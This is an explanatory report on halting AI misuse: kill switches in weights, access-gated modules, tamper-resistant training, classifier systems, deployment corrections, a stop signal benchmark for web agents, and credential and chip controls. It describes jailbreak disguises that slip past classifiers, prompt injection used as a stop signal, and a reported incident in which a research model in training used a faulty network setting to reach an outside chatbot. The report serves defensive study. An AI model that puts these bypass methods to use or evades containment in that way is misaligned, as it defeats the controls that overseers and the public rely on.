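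Although the trapdoor resists fine-tuning, Katz and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows about it and has access to the weights would find it "relatively easy to uncover and revert". It could still stop people who don't know it is there, but the paper is public, and one capable person could share a copy of the model without it. On a hosted model, attackers can't reach the weights, so the trapdoor could add an extra layer of protection with little overhead. The provider can also run classifiers and update them without changing the model.

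The researchers also built versions of the trapdoor that crashed the model when a prompt contained a passcode phrase. This worked almost every time on two small models. They intended it to let an owner check whether someone else's service was secretly running its model. It may be the closest thing so far to a kill switch inside the weights. But someone has to enter the phrase, and a thief with a private copy has no reason to. If the phrase leaked, any customer could use it to crash the legitimate service's model. Katz and colleagues accept that a hidden trigger may look like a backdoor and make people distrust the model.

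### Stops that depend on who is asking

Circuit breakers and the trapdoor respond to what a request is about, regardless of who makes it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a stop that also depends on the user's credentials.

The developer would add a small expert module to the model for each restricted field, such as advanced virology. Each module would have a gate that opens when the model needs that module. During training, only examples from the restricted field would update the module, so the specialist knowledge should collect there. Suppose a user asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. As the model starts to answer, the virology gate opens. Software outside the model detects this and checks whether the user is authorised, for example through confirmed employment at a recognised research institution. If not,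 the software halts the answer.

This design is attractive because the model's own use of specialist knowledge is the trigger. An attacker can disguise the wording of a request, but if the design works, the model still has to open the gate to give a useful answer. Splitting a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions should also help less, since each specialist question would open the gate again. Wybitul also allows for a graded response. When it is unclear whether an answer belongs to a restricted field, the system could let the model continue and keep a log for review.

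The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments. Nobody knows whether a large model's virology knowledge would stay in one module, or whether the gate would open reliably without many false alarms. As with other access checks, an attacker could also take over an approved account. The design does little about stolen weights because the authorisation check runs outside the model. Someone running a private copy could leave out the check and still have the expert module.

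Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, have since built and tested the modules, though not the gate that detects when the model needs one. Their method, GRAM, adds several small modules beside the main component of each layer. The layer's output is then

output = core(h) + m₁ × virology(h) + m₂ × cybersecurity(h) + …

where each m is 1 if the provider has switched the module on and 0 if not. During training, text from a restricted field always updates that field's module and only sometimes updates the rest of the network. A provider could then run one model and switch on the cybersecurity module only for customers it has approved.

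The researchers trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They compared these with models trained without the restricted text, since leaving it out is the most reliable known way to keep knowledge out of a model. GRAM came close to the same result with one training run, whereas training a separate model for each of the five combinations they tested took five runs.

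Roland and colleagues score a model's performance in a field by the fraction of training a normal model needed to predict text in that field equally well. A score of 1 matches the fully trained normal model. In a preliminary test on children's stories, topics with their module switched on scored about 0.95 on average, while one topic with its module off scored 0.61. The score doesn't fall to zero because general language ability helps with any subject. The gap between fields that were on and off grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models.

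GRAM also worked better than data filtering when labels were incomplete. A developer can't identify every document about virology, and the main network can learn from any that are missed. When only half of the training data was labelled, GRAM models scored 0.60 on fields they were supposed to lack, compared with 0.85 for models trained on filtered data. Once a module has begun to specialise in a subject, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

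For an open release, the developer could delete a module before publishing the weights. A downloader couldn't turn the module back on and would have to teach the model the subject again. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering the training data did, but they allowed the attacker only about half a million tokens (word fragments) of text. They expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover some of the ability. They haven't shown that the separation survives post-training, and they measured how well the models predict text without testing whether the models could help with a dangerous task.

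### Weights that resist retraining

If retraining is the usual way to undo a safeguard, a developer might try to make the weights hard to retrain. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), an early paper with this aim, argued for making a model as harmless as possible even in the hands of people who have its weights. It described an initial algorithm intended to stop others from fine-tuning a model to extract demographic information about people.

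Tamirisa and colleagues developed the idea for larger models in a method called TAR. Their training program repeatedly plays the part of an attacker. In each round it fine-tunes the model on restricted material for 64 steps, checks how the attacked version behaves, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The training tries to minimise

λ₁ × (average success of the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability)

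where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. For dangerous knowledge, the team ran 750 rounds on Llama 3 8B.

The test of TAR used multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons, where guessing gives 25%. The original model scored 70.5%. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the TAR version scored 35.2% on average, while every earlier method in the comparison scored at least 61%. A few kinds of attack still worked. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

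Independent testing has reduced confidence in the method. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, including versions with TAR and circuit breakers. They tuned each attack for maximum effect, but counted it only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general benchmark. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR lowered the worst result for Llama 3 8B from 0.88 to about 0.76, but the TAR version scored only 0.18 on the general benchmark before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

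Part of the difference between these studies comes from who tests the defences. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands of steps of retraining, while outside teams have confirmed only several hundred. A defence trained against one set of attacks may have little effect on others. Some defences helped against a deliberately weak attack, and one cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may be useful against accidental damage or a careless attacker, but none in the study withstood attacks at full strength.

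A newer approach, described in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, is designed so that harmful retraining ruins the model. The method, SEAM, links what the model learns from harmful data to what it learns from harmless data, so fine-tuning it to be harmful should also damage its general abilities. This works only if the attacker retrains the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports attacks on SEAM and TAR that involved no retraining and succeeded between 16% and 96% of the time, depending on the model and the test. The paper proposes additional training to resist these attacks, but it also concludes that the existing defences leave the harmful knowledge in place.

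The most durable results come from keeping dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed documents about biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main training set, and a two-stage version of the filtering added less than 1% to the computation required. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated ability. They resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times what the other defences in the comparison could withstand. This retraining used about 600 times as much text as the GRAM test allowed.

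Even so, each of those attacks took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a state, a company or a well-funded criminal group could afford far more computing power. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Adding circuit breakers helped prevent this, but an attack that used two methods together defeated every combination of defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

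Filtering training data works best for subjects that have their own literature, such as the details of particular pathogens. It is less promising for cyberattacks, since a developer could remove articles about hacking but could hardly remove all material on programming. But unlike a circuit breaker or a trapdoor, filtering leaves no mechanism for someone with the weights to look for and disable.

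## Stops run by the developer's service

Every request to a hosted model and every answer from it passes through computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, so the developer doesn't need to hide a stop in the weights. The developer can cut off a single reply within seconds, close an account the next day or withdraw the model from everyone.

### Where a request can be halted

Suppose someone wants help making a toxic chemical and hides the question in a long piece of computer code. Each function returns a harmless-looking fragment of text, and the person asks the model to join the fragments and answer the resulting question.

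An input classifier scores the prompt before the model starts to answer, and the service refuses if the score is too high. A prompt that splits a dangerous question into fragments may well get through, since no fragment is dangerous by itself. A linear probe on the model's internal activations may do better, because the model has to put the question together in order to answer it. An output classifier then checks the answer as the model writes it, a few words at a time, and can stop it partway. By then the model has often reassembled the fragments, which makes the attack easier to recognise.

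If the whole answer gets through, the developer may still find the conversation in its logs and suspend the account. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access. When many accounts use the same trick, the developer can restrict a capability for everyone. For example, it can limit how much text the model accepts at once, which leaves less room to hide fragments. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model, which ends the attack on this service but also stops everyone else from using the model there.

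### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented checks on individual requests are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, named after a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. Claude should help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Anthropic uses the rules to generate many artificial examples and trains the classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, it can change the rules and generate new examples.

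*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system, which had one classifier for the input and another for the output. Anthropic reports that the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, although participants in a contest with cash rewards still found one universal jailbreak. The system used 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

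Checking the input and output separately let some attacks through. Attackers got past the input classifier by scattering a question through computer code, and past the output classifier by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients. These disguises also made the model less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A jailbroken model may therefore give much worse help than its usual test scores suggest. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

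The newer system judges the question and answer together:

1. A linear probe checks every exchange while the model is writing. It calculates a weighted sum of the model's internal activity and averages the result over successive tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set it off.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the service sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by further training a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic went to this second check.
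3. The service combines the two results, as 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score, and stops the answer if the total is too high.

Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe also needs very little extra computing, since it reuses numbers the model has already calculated. For a model of about 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Anthropic puts the extra computing for the whole system at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

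Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the new system in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No attack got answers to all eight with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. In the older design, testers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times as many per attempt. Because these counts are small, a gap at least this large in the new system's favour would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the two systems were equally strong.

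The lack of a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The contest found none for an earlier two-stage version either, but expert testers outside the contest found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic describes the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The paper supports a smaller drop of about a third, because the older design refused 0.073% of requests when Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs on real traffic. Two intermediate versions refused fewer requests than the new system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The 0.05% was measured over a month in which the new system scored live requests without acting on them, and includes any harmful requests that the system correctly flagged.

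The average may hide large differences between users. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so biologists and chemists probably get more refusals than the average user.

### The safety margin

A classifier's refusal rate is partly the developer's choice. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how many attacks got through.

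Any threshold involves a trade-off, because harmless and harmful requests can get similar scores. A vaccine researcher's question and an attacker's disguised one might both score 0.6 out of 1. If the developer blocks only scores above 0.9, where nearly every request is harmful, the attacker's question gets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 blocks both questions. The range from 0.5 to 0.9 is then a safety margin, in which the developer knowingly blocks some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones pass. A developer can also add another classifier in response to a particular incident, as Anthropic did after the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

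The widest reasonable margin depends on what happens to a flagged request. Anthropic's probe can flag 5.5% of traffic because a flag only leads to a second check. If each flag ended the conversation, the service would refuse about one request in 18, and few customers would accept that.

### Why most flagged users may be innocent

Suspending people is harder to justify than refusing single requests, because malicious users are rare. Take a hypothetical service with a million users, of whom 100 want help with a weapon. Suppose that over a month its classifier flags 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It flags 95 malicious users and about 5,000 innocent ones, so 98% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. In general,

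share of flagged users who are malicious = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, the share of all users who are malicious (here 0.0001), s is the share of malicious users that the classifier flags and f is the share of innocent users that it flags. The table shows how the result changes with better classifiers.

| Hypothetical classifier | Malicious users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flagged users who are malicious |
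|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Flags every malicious user | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Makes a tenth as many false positives | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| Followed by a second, independent check with the same error rates | 90 | 25 | 78% |

Catching the last few malicious users barely changes the share, while reducing false positives helps a great deal. The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the checks make independent mistakes, which real checks rarely do. If a toxicologist's questions set off one classifier, they are likely to set off another and may also worry a human reviewer.

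A 2% chance that a user is malicious can still justify a mild response. Acting on a flag does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the user is malicious, H is the harm that acting would prevent and C is the cost to an innocent user. With p at about 2%, H has to be more than about 50 times C. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent easily passes this test, since a mistaken refusal costs a chemist a few minutes. Suspending a company whose products run on the model may not pass it.

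Heavy users are also more likely to have a request stopped by mistake. If a classifier wrongly stopped 0.05% of requests at random, a person who sent 1,000 requests would have a 39% chance of being wrongly stopped at least once. A developer that suspended accounts after one stopped request would soon lock out many of its most active customers.

### Deployment corrections

The idea of matching the response to the danger predates these classifiers. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, drew on the way security teams respond to computer break-ins. They also adapted an earlier list of deployment controls by Shevlane and colleagues. Their measures fall into five groups, which run roughly from mildest to most drastic:

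- restrictions on users, such as blocking particular people or admitting only approved ones;
- limits on frequency, such as a maximum number of prompts per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering outputs or withdrawing the option to fine-tune;
- restrictions on uses, such as banning high-stakes applications or cutting the model off from other software;
- shutdown, which can mean withdrawing the model, cutting the power to its computers, destroying it, or forbidding its return until independent reviewers approve.

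The list amounts to a graded response, but O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to combine measures from different groups. In one of their examples, a developer finds evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Managers call an emergency meeting and decide to limit the model to customers who need it for safety and move everyone else back to the previous model until the company has fixed the problem. This halts most use of the dangerous model and still gives the other customers a model to use, provided the older one doesn't have the same weakness.

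Some of these measures should take effect automatically, because a person would act too late to stop a dangerous answer from reaching the user. Others need human judgement, since no list of thresholds will cover every danger. The paper leaves open who should have the authority to order a stop, but it describes a Toyota system that let any production worker pull a cord to pause the line. Sharing this authority makes it less likely that one manager holds up a warning, though it also makes mistaken stops more likely.

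A complete shutdown can break customers' products and, in some industries, lead to deaths. It can also drive customers to a less careful competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, when few people depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more products relied on them. They advised developers to agree on a fallback with safety-critical customers in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and to include the power to restrict access in contracts. Lawmakers have since proposed requiring developers to have some of these powers.

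### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models in its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system tracks jobs such as training and testing, and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

A research job can't produce anything unless OpenAI's inference servers run the model for it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, monitoring software sends Control Room the identity of any job that should stop. The next time the job requests output, the servers check its permission and refuse. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store recent permissions to save work, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. The stop works even if researchers haven't built one into their own programs.

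If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers reject all the jobs it covers. This rule is sensible in research, where a false alarm delays an experiment. If a public service used the same rule, a fault in the safeguard could cut off hospitals and businesses.

The 35-second limit doesn't apply to ChatGPT or OpenAI's other public services. 凤凰网 reports that these run on a more centralised system, which OpenAI says already has ways to take models down and respond to emergencies. The limit also excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but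 the job ran for another two and a half hours.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had required staff to pause an internal activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert about it was false. If the rule already covered this job, OpenAI exceeded its own limit fivefold. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) blamed a failed kill switch. Control Room should help if the delay came from carrying out the halt, but much less if it came from deciding to halt.

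OpenAI has since automated the stop in one situation. If a research model reaches the internet, the system pauses the work and alerts security staff, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). An internet connection is a good automatic trigger because software can usually detect one, whereas a customer's intent to misuse an answer is much harder to detect.

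OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet the company's standards. After release, classifiers block dangerous requests as they arrive, and AI agents and human reviewers later investigate suspected misuse, sometimes by combining evidence from several accounts. 日本時事新聞 adds that approved security specialists and life scientists can get access to stronger abilities through the Daybreak and Rosalind programmes.

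OpenAI also wants to justify its frontier training with safety cases. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about the risks of operating a system, and other industries where failures can kill people already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

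The guidelines concern training, so even a complete safety case of this kind would provide little evidence about whether customers could jailbreak the released model. A convincing case for a stop against misuse would need evidence about how often the developer detects misuse, how long it takes to decide on a stop, and how fast the switch works.

### What the service can't reach

A halt can't take back an answer that the user has already saved. Checking the answer as it is generated limits how much an attacker gets, but the attacker keeps whatever appeared before the halt. In one set of tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer, and they acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

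Attackers can also divide a project across conversations or accounts, so that each question looks like ordinary chemistry. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time then has little evidence of the project. Investigators may later connect the accounts, perhaps after the attacker has all the answers. If someone who needs 20 answers puts four questions to each of five companies, each company has only a fifth of the record. O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers share information about threats with one another and with governments, within the limits of competition law and confidentiality. Sharing would help most with known attackers and methods, since companies can hardly pool every customer's conversations.

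None of these measures works on a copy of the weights that somebody else controls. O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for openly published models. Partner companies may have copies of even a hosted model, so its developer needs their cooperation to withdraw it completely.

Outside copies can also make a hosted model harder to protect. In one scenario in *Deployment corrections*, attackers use a leaked model to develop jailbreaks for a stronger hosted one faster than its developer can block them. The developer considers keeping the service open to trusted customers, but the leaked model might also help attackers break into those customers' accounts. The developer therefore withdraws the hosted model from everyone until it has strengthened the safeguards, while the leaked model remains in use.

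## Stopping agents and copies outside the developer's control

A developer can't recall a leaked or published model. Copies run without contacting the developer, and nobody keeps a list of who has one. If a website removes the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can upload them elsewhere. In early 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers. Somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later, and copies kept circulating after Meta asked websites to take them down.

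Even a very thorough search would probably miss some copies. Suppose there are 1,000 and a worldwide search has a 99% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of finding them all is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and one missed copy is enough to replace the rest. A model may be easier to contain in the first few hours after it is stolen, while the thief has only one copy, but police who seized that copy couldn't know whether the thief had made others.

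Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, stress prevention, such as securing model weights better, limiting open release, or not training the most dangerous models. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more capable AI.

After a copy leaves the developer's control, other people still control some of the things it needs. An agent has to visit websites, log in to accounts and run on somebody's chips, so website owners, companies that issue credentials, cloud providers and chip makers can all obstruct it without the developer's help. They have much less influence over someone who runs a model on their own computer and only reads its answers, because that person needs chips but no website or account.

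### Signals on the websites an agent visits

An agent can mistake text on a web page for its instructions. Criminals exploit this by hiding commands in pages, a technique called prompt injection. A website owner could use the same weakness to tell a malicious agent to stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) introduced KILLBENCH, a test of this idea that was revised in 2026 with newer models.

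KILLBENCH has 550 harmful tasks and 250 harmless ones. The harmful tasks start from 55 requests, covering misuse such as harassment, cybercrime and the collection of personal details, and the team rewrote each request in ten known jailbreak styles. The agents worked on test websites, where the second page they opened always contained one of four signals:

- a command disguised as a message from the system running the agent;
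- a legal notice that bars automated visitors and cites computer misuse laws;
- a string of apparently meaningless characters, which a program had optimised to make a small Llama model refuse;
- AutoGuard, a text that a program selected from 100 AI-written candidates because it worked best across a range of other models.

The team tried these on four types of agent. The first three were an ordinary text agent, an agent that also saw images of the page, and an agent whose operator had told it to ignore stop signals. Each of these ran on Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B. The fourth type used a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 that someone had altered to remove its refusals.

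Some agents refuse a harmful task before they reach the signal, so Lee and colleagues mainly report a conditional halt rate, which leaves those agents out:

conditional halt rate = share that halt at the signal ÷ (1 − share that refuse before it)

Suppose that out of 100 agents with harmful tasks, 40 refuse on their own before reaching the stop signal, and 30 of the remaining 60 halt when they read it. The conditional halt rate is then 50%. An agent counts as halting only if it stops immediately, and one that does part of the task after reading the signal and then stops goes into a separate category.

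The table gives this rate for the ordinary text agent and the uncensored agent. The last column shows how AutoGuard did against agents instructed to ignore it.

| Model | Disguised command | Legal notice | Optimised string | AutoGuard | AutoGuard, agent told to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 73% | 11% | 83% | 19% |
| Grok 4.3 | 89% | 28% | 5% | 74% | 32% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 45% | 14% | 2% | 48% | 13% |
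| Gemma 4 31B | 20% | 3% | 1% | 22% | 1% |
| Uncensored Qwen3.5 35B | 36% | 0% | 0% | 39% | not tested |

How often agents halted depended heavily on the model. Averaged over all signals and the three agent types, GPT-5.2 halted 46% of the time and Gemma 4 only 9%. Agents that saw images were the easiest to stop, and AutoGuard halted 98% of those running on Grok 4.3. The kind of misuse and the jailbreak style made much less difference.

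For deliberate misuse, the last column is probably the most relevant, because anyone who runs a malicious agent can easily add an instruction to ignore stop signals. With that instruction, no signal halted more than about a third of the agents on any model.

The uncensored model never refused a harmful task on its own, but more than a third of its runs halted when they encountered the disguised command or AutoGuard. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing the refusals changed how the model treats its user's requests but not its tendency to obey text that looks like a system instruction. The legal notice relied on the model's respect for the law, which may have been removed along with the refusals. An attacker could combine an uncensored model with an instruction to ignore signals, but KILLBENCH has no results for that combination.

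These rates are upper bounds, because every agent that reached the second page saw the signal. A real agent might never visit the right page, or it might work from screenshots and miss text hidden in the page's code. If a signal halts 74% of the malicious agents that read it, but only half of them read it, it stops 37% of all malicious agents.

It is also unclear how many of the halts the signals caused. With no signal, GPT-5.2 carried only 38% of the harmful tasks through to the end and Qwen3.6 61%, so some of their agents might have stopped anyway. Grok 4.3 finished 93% without a signal, which makes its results more convincing. In most halts at the disguised command or AutoGuard, the ordinary agent cited the signal in its written reasoning, which is further evidence that these two texts had an effect. The team ran each combination only once and didn't measure whether an agent that carried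 on succeeded in doing harm.

### What the signals did to harmless agents

A signal that stopped every agent would score perfectly on harmful tasks and make the website useless to legitimate agents. KILLBENCH therefore includes a second measure, the cost of halting:

cost = (harmless tasks completed without the signal − harmless tasks completed with it) ÷ share of harmful tasks halted

If a signal halts 30% of harmful tasks and cuts success on harmless ones from 40% to 10%, the ratio of lost success to harmful tasks halted is 30 ÷ 30 = 1. This ratio was measured only for GPT-5.2, using the halt rate averaged over three agent types.

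| Signal | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks halted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | – | – |
| Disguised command | 1% | 53% | 1.5 |
| Legal notice | 2% | 32% | 2.4 |
| Optimised string | 48% | 6% | 4.9 |
| AutoGuard | 22% | 50% | 1.1 |

Every signal disrupted harmless agents. The command and the legal notice stopped almost all useful work, and the optimised string disrupted a considerable amount even though it halted hardly any agents. Among the effective signals, AutoGuard disrupted harmless agents the least. Lee and colleagues think this is because it leads a model to judge its task illegitimate, whereas the command only gives an order. That may be part of the explanation, but AutoGuard's text denies permission for every task, so it gives an agent little reason to treat a harmless one differently.

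A ratio near 1 understates the damage, because it compares the percentage of useful tasks ruined with the percentage of attacks halted, and harmless agents are far more common than malicious ones. If a website had 1,000 harmless agent visits for every malicious one, AutoGuard would ruin about 1,130 useful tasks for each attack it halted. Lee and colleagues suggest that website owners could reduce the damage by placing a signal only where misuse would do most harm, such as on payment pages or tools for exporting data in bulk. They present their signals as a starting point for research and not as ready to use.

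Better security may make the signals less effective. Criminals use commands hidden in web pages to hijack legitimate agents, so developers are trying to stop their models from obeying such commands. A model that learns to ignore a criminal's hidden command will probably ignore a website owner's too. Lee and colleagues would eventually like websites to have an authenticated channel for telling agents what they may do. Legitimate developers might well adopt it, but a criminal running an altered copy would have no reason to.

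### Taking away an agent's credentials

Revoking a password or access token works whether or not the agent cooperates. An access token is data that proves to a service that the holder has permission to use it. Once the token is revoked, the service rejects it no matter which model sends the request, so revocation is one of the few stops that work equally well against a hosted model and a stolen copy.

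GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) describes how administrators at a company that uses GitHub, a service for storing and sharing software, can now revoke a single type of credential during a security incident, such as a user's personal access tokens, and leave the others working. Previously, they had to revoke all of a user's credentials at once. A narrower stop is easier to use early, before anyone is sure what has happened, because a mistake interrupts less work.

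Products for stopping a company's own agents need more preparation. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains how to set up its Agent Kill Switch. A company using it registers every agent and gives it a verified identity. The agent presents this identity each time it sends a request to a model through a gateway, a server that checks the traffic. Software flags agents that show signs of trouble, such as leaking personal data or trying to gain extra privileges. A person reviews the evidence and decides whether to quarantine the agent. If they do, the gateway refuses the agent's identity, and the company can restore access within seconds if the alarm was false.

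The switch cuts the agent off from the model, but only at gateways where the company has installed it. According to Axios, MuleSoft's parent company Salesforce says the kill order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only of routes through those gateways. An agent with a private copy of a model, or a stolen password to another system, could keep operating.

Shutting off an agent can also be too slow. Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, has an agent kill switch that requires an administrator to disable three separate records by hand. The agent then can't get new access tokens, but the ones it already holds work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. If tokens last an hour, the agent could keep its access for most of an hour after the switch is used.

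An outside attacker's agent won't be on any company's register. The victim can still revoke the credentials the agent stole, provided someone notices the theft and knows which ones it took. Intruders often create new accounts once inside a network, so revoking the stolen credentials may not be enough.

### Cutting off computing power

Every copy of a model runs on physical machines. If an attacker rents them, the cloud provider can close the account and stop the machines, but it first has to connect the attack to the customer. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing an AI system through its internet address and requiring cloud companies to check customers' identities more strictly. An attacker who works through hacked computers in several countries would be much harder to trace.

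Barnett and colleagues grade the technology for various controls as high, medium or low in readiness. They give a high grade to restricting or shutting down computing at a data centre, meaning that no technical obstacle remains. This doesn't contradict Colgan and colleagues' finding that US officials can't lawfully and quickly cut the power, because that finding is mainly about legal authority. A British proposal on data centres would grant such authority, but whether governments should have it is a separate question.

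Shutting down a whole data centre would also stop every other customer's work there. If only one customer is misusing a system, the provider would do much less damage by stopping just that customer's machines. A wider shutdown makes more sense if a system is spreading between machines faster than anyone can identify the affected ones.

Stopping a system is much harder if copies are running on personal computers. Barnett and colleagues doubt that shutting down such a system is technically feasible. They mention several measures for further research, namely switching off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, and spreading cyber weapons. Any of these could easily do more harm than the attack it was meant to stop.

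### Chips that need a licence

The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposed chips that need a licence to operate. A security module on the chip would check for a valid key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If the owner turned out to have smuggled the chip, the issuer would withhold the next key. Some commercial hardware already uses licences of this kind.

If a regulator refuses to renew a chip's licence key, the chip can keep running until its current key expires. With 30-day keys, that might take almost a month. One-hour keys would stop the chip within an hour, but if the licensing server failed for an afternoon, every chip that relied on it would stop, including those in hospitals. Because a licence controls the chip and not the program running on it, the issuer would also need other evidence that a particular chip was running a dangerous model.

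The lock is difficult to secure against someone who owns the chip. In another report from December 2024, CNAS points to Apple's Secure Enclave, a module that lets iPhones and MacBooks run only legitimate system software. Apple's module shows that such controls can be reliable in products that millions of people use. But a state or a well-funded smuggler could take a data-centre chip apart in a laboratory, and CNAS says existing technology needs hardening before anyone relies on it against such opponents.

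*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more robust design, in which thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip would separately check for current authorisation and block essential functions without it. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks instead of one, but the design requires new chips. The same researchers had earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware, the basic software built into a device, as the fastest option because it uses security hardware that chips already have. The firmware version is more vulnerable to physical attack because an attacker may need to disable only a single point.

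Requiring a licence for every advanced chip is still only a proposal. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate.

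A related idea is to tie the model to the hardware, so that stolen weights wouldn't run on ordinary chips. Barnett and colleagues give this their lowest readiness grade, which means it doesn't yet have a working prototype. It also couldn't help with models that developers have already published in a form that runs on ordinary chips.

### Tracking where chips are

Location tracking is closer to everyday use than licensing. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key, or another device could answer for it.

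Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in roughly this way (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Nvidia announced a tool in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory tracking, reports working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. Barnett and colleagues gave on-chip tracking their lowest grade in July 2025, but they had in mind secure hardware features. A system that a determined owner can't fool is much harder to build than software that reports a location.

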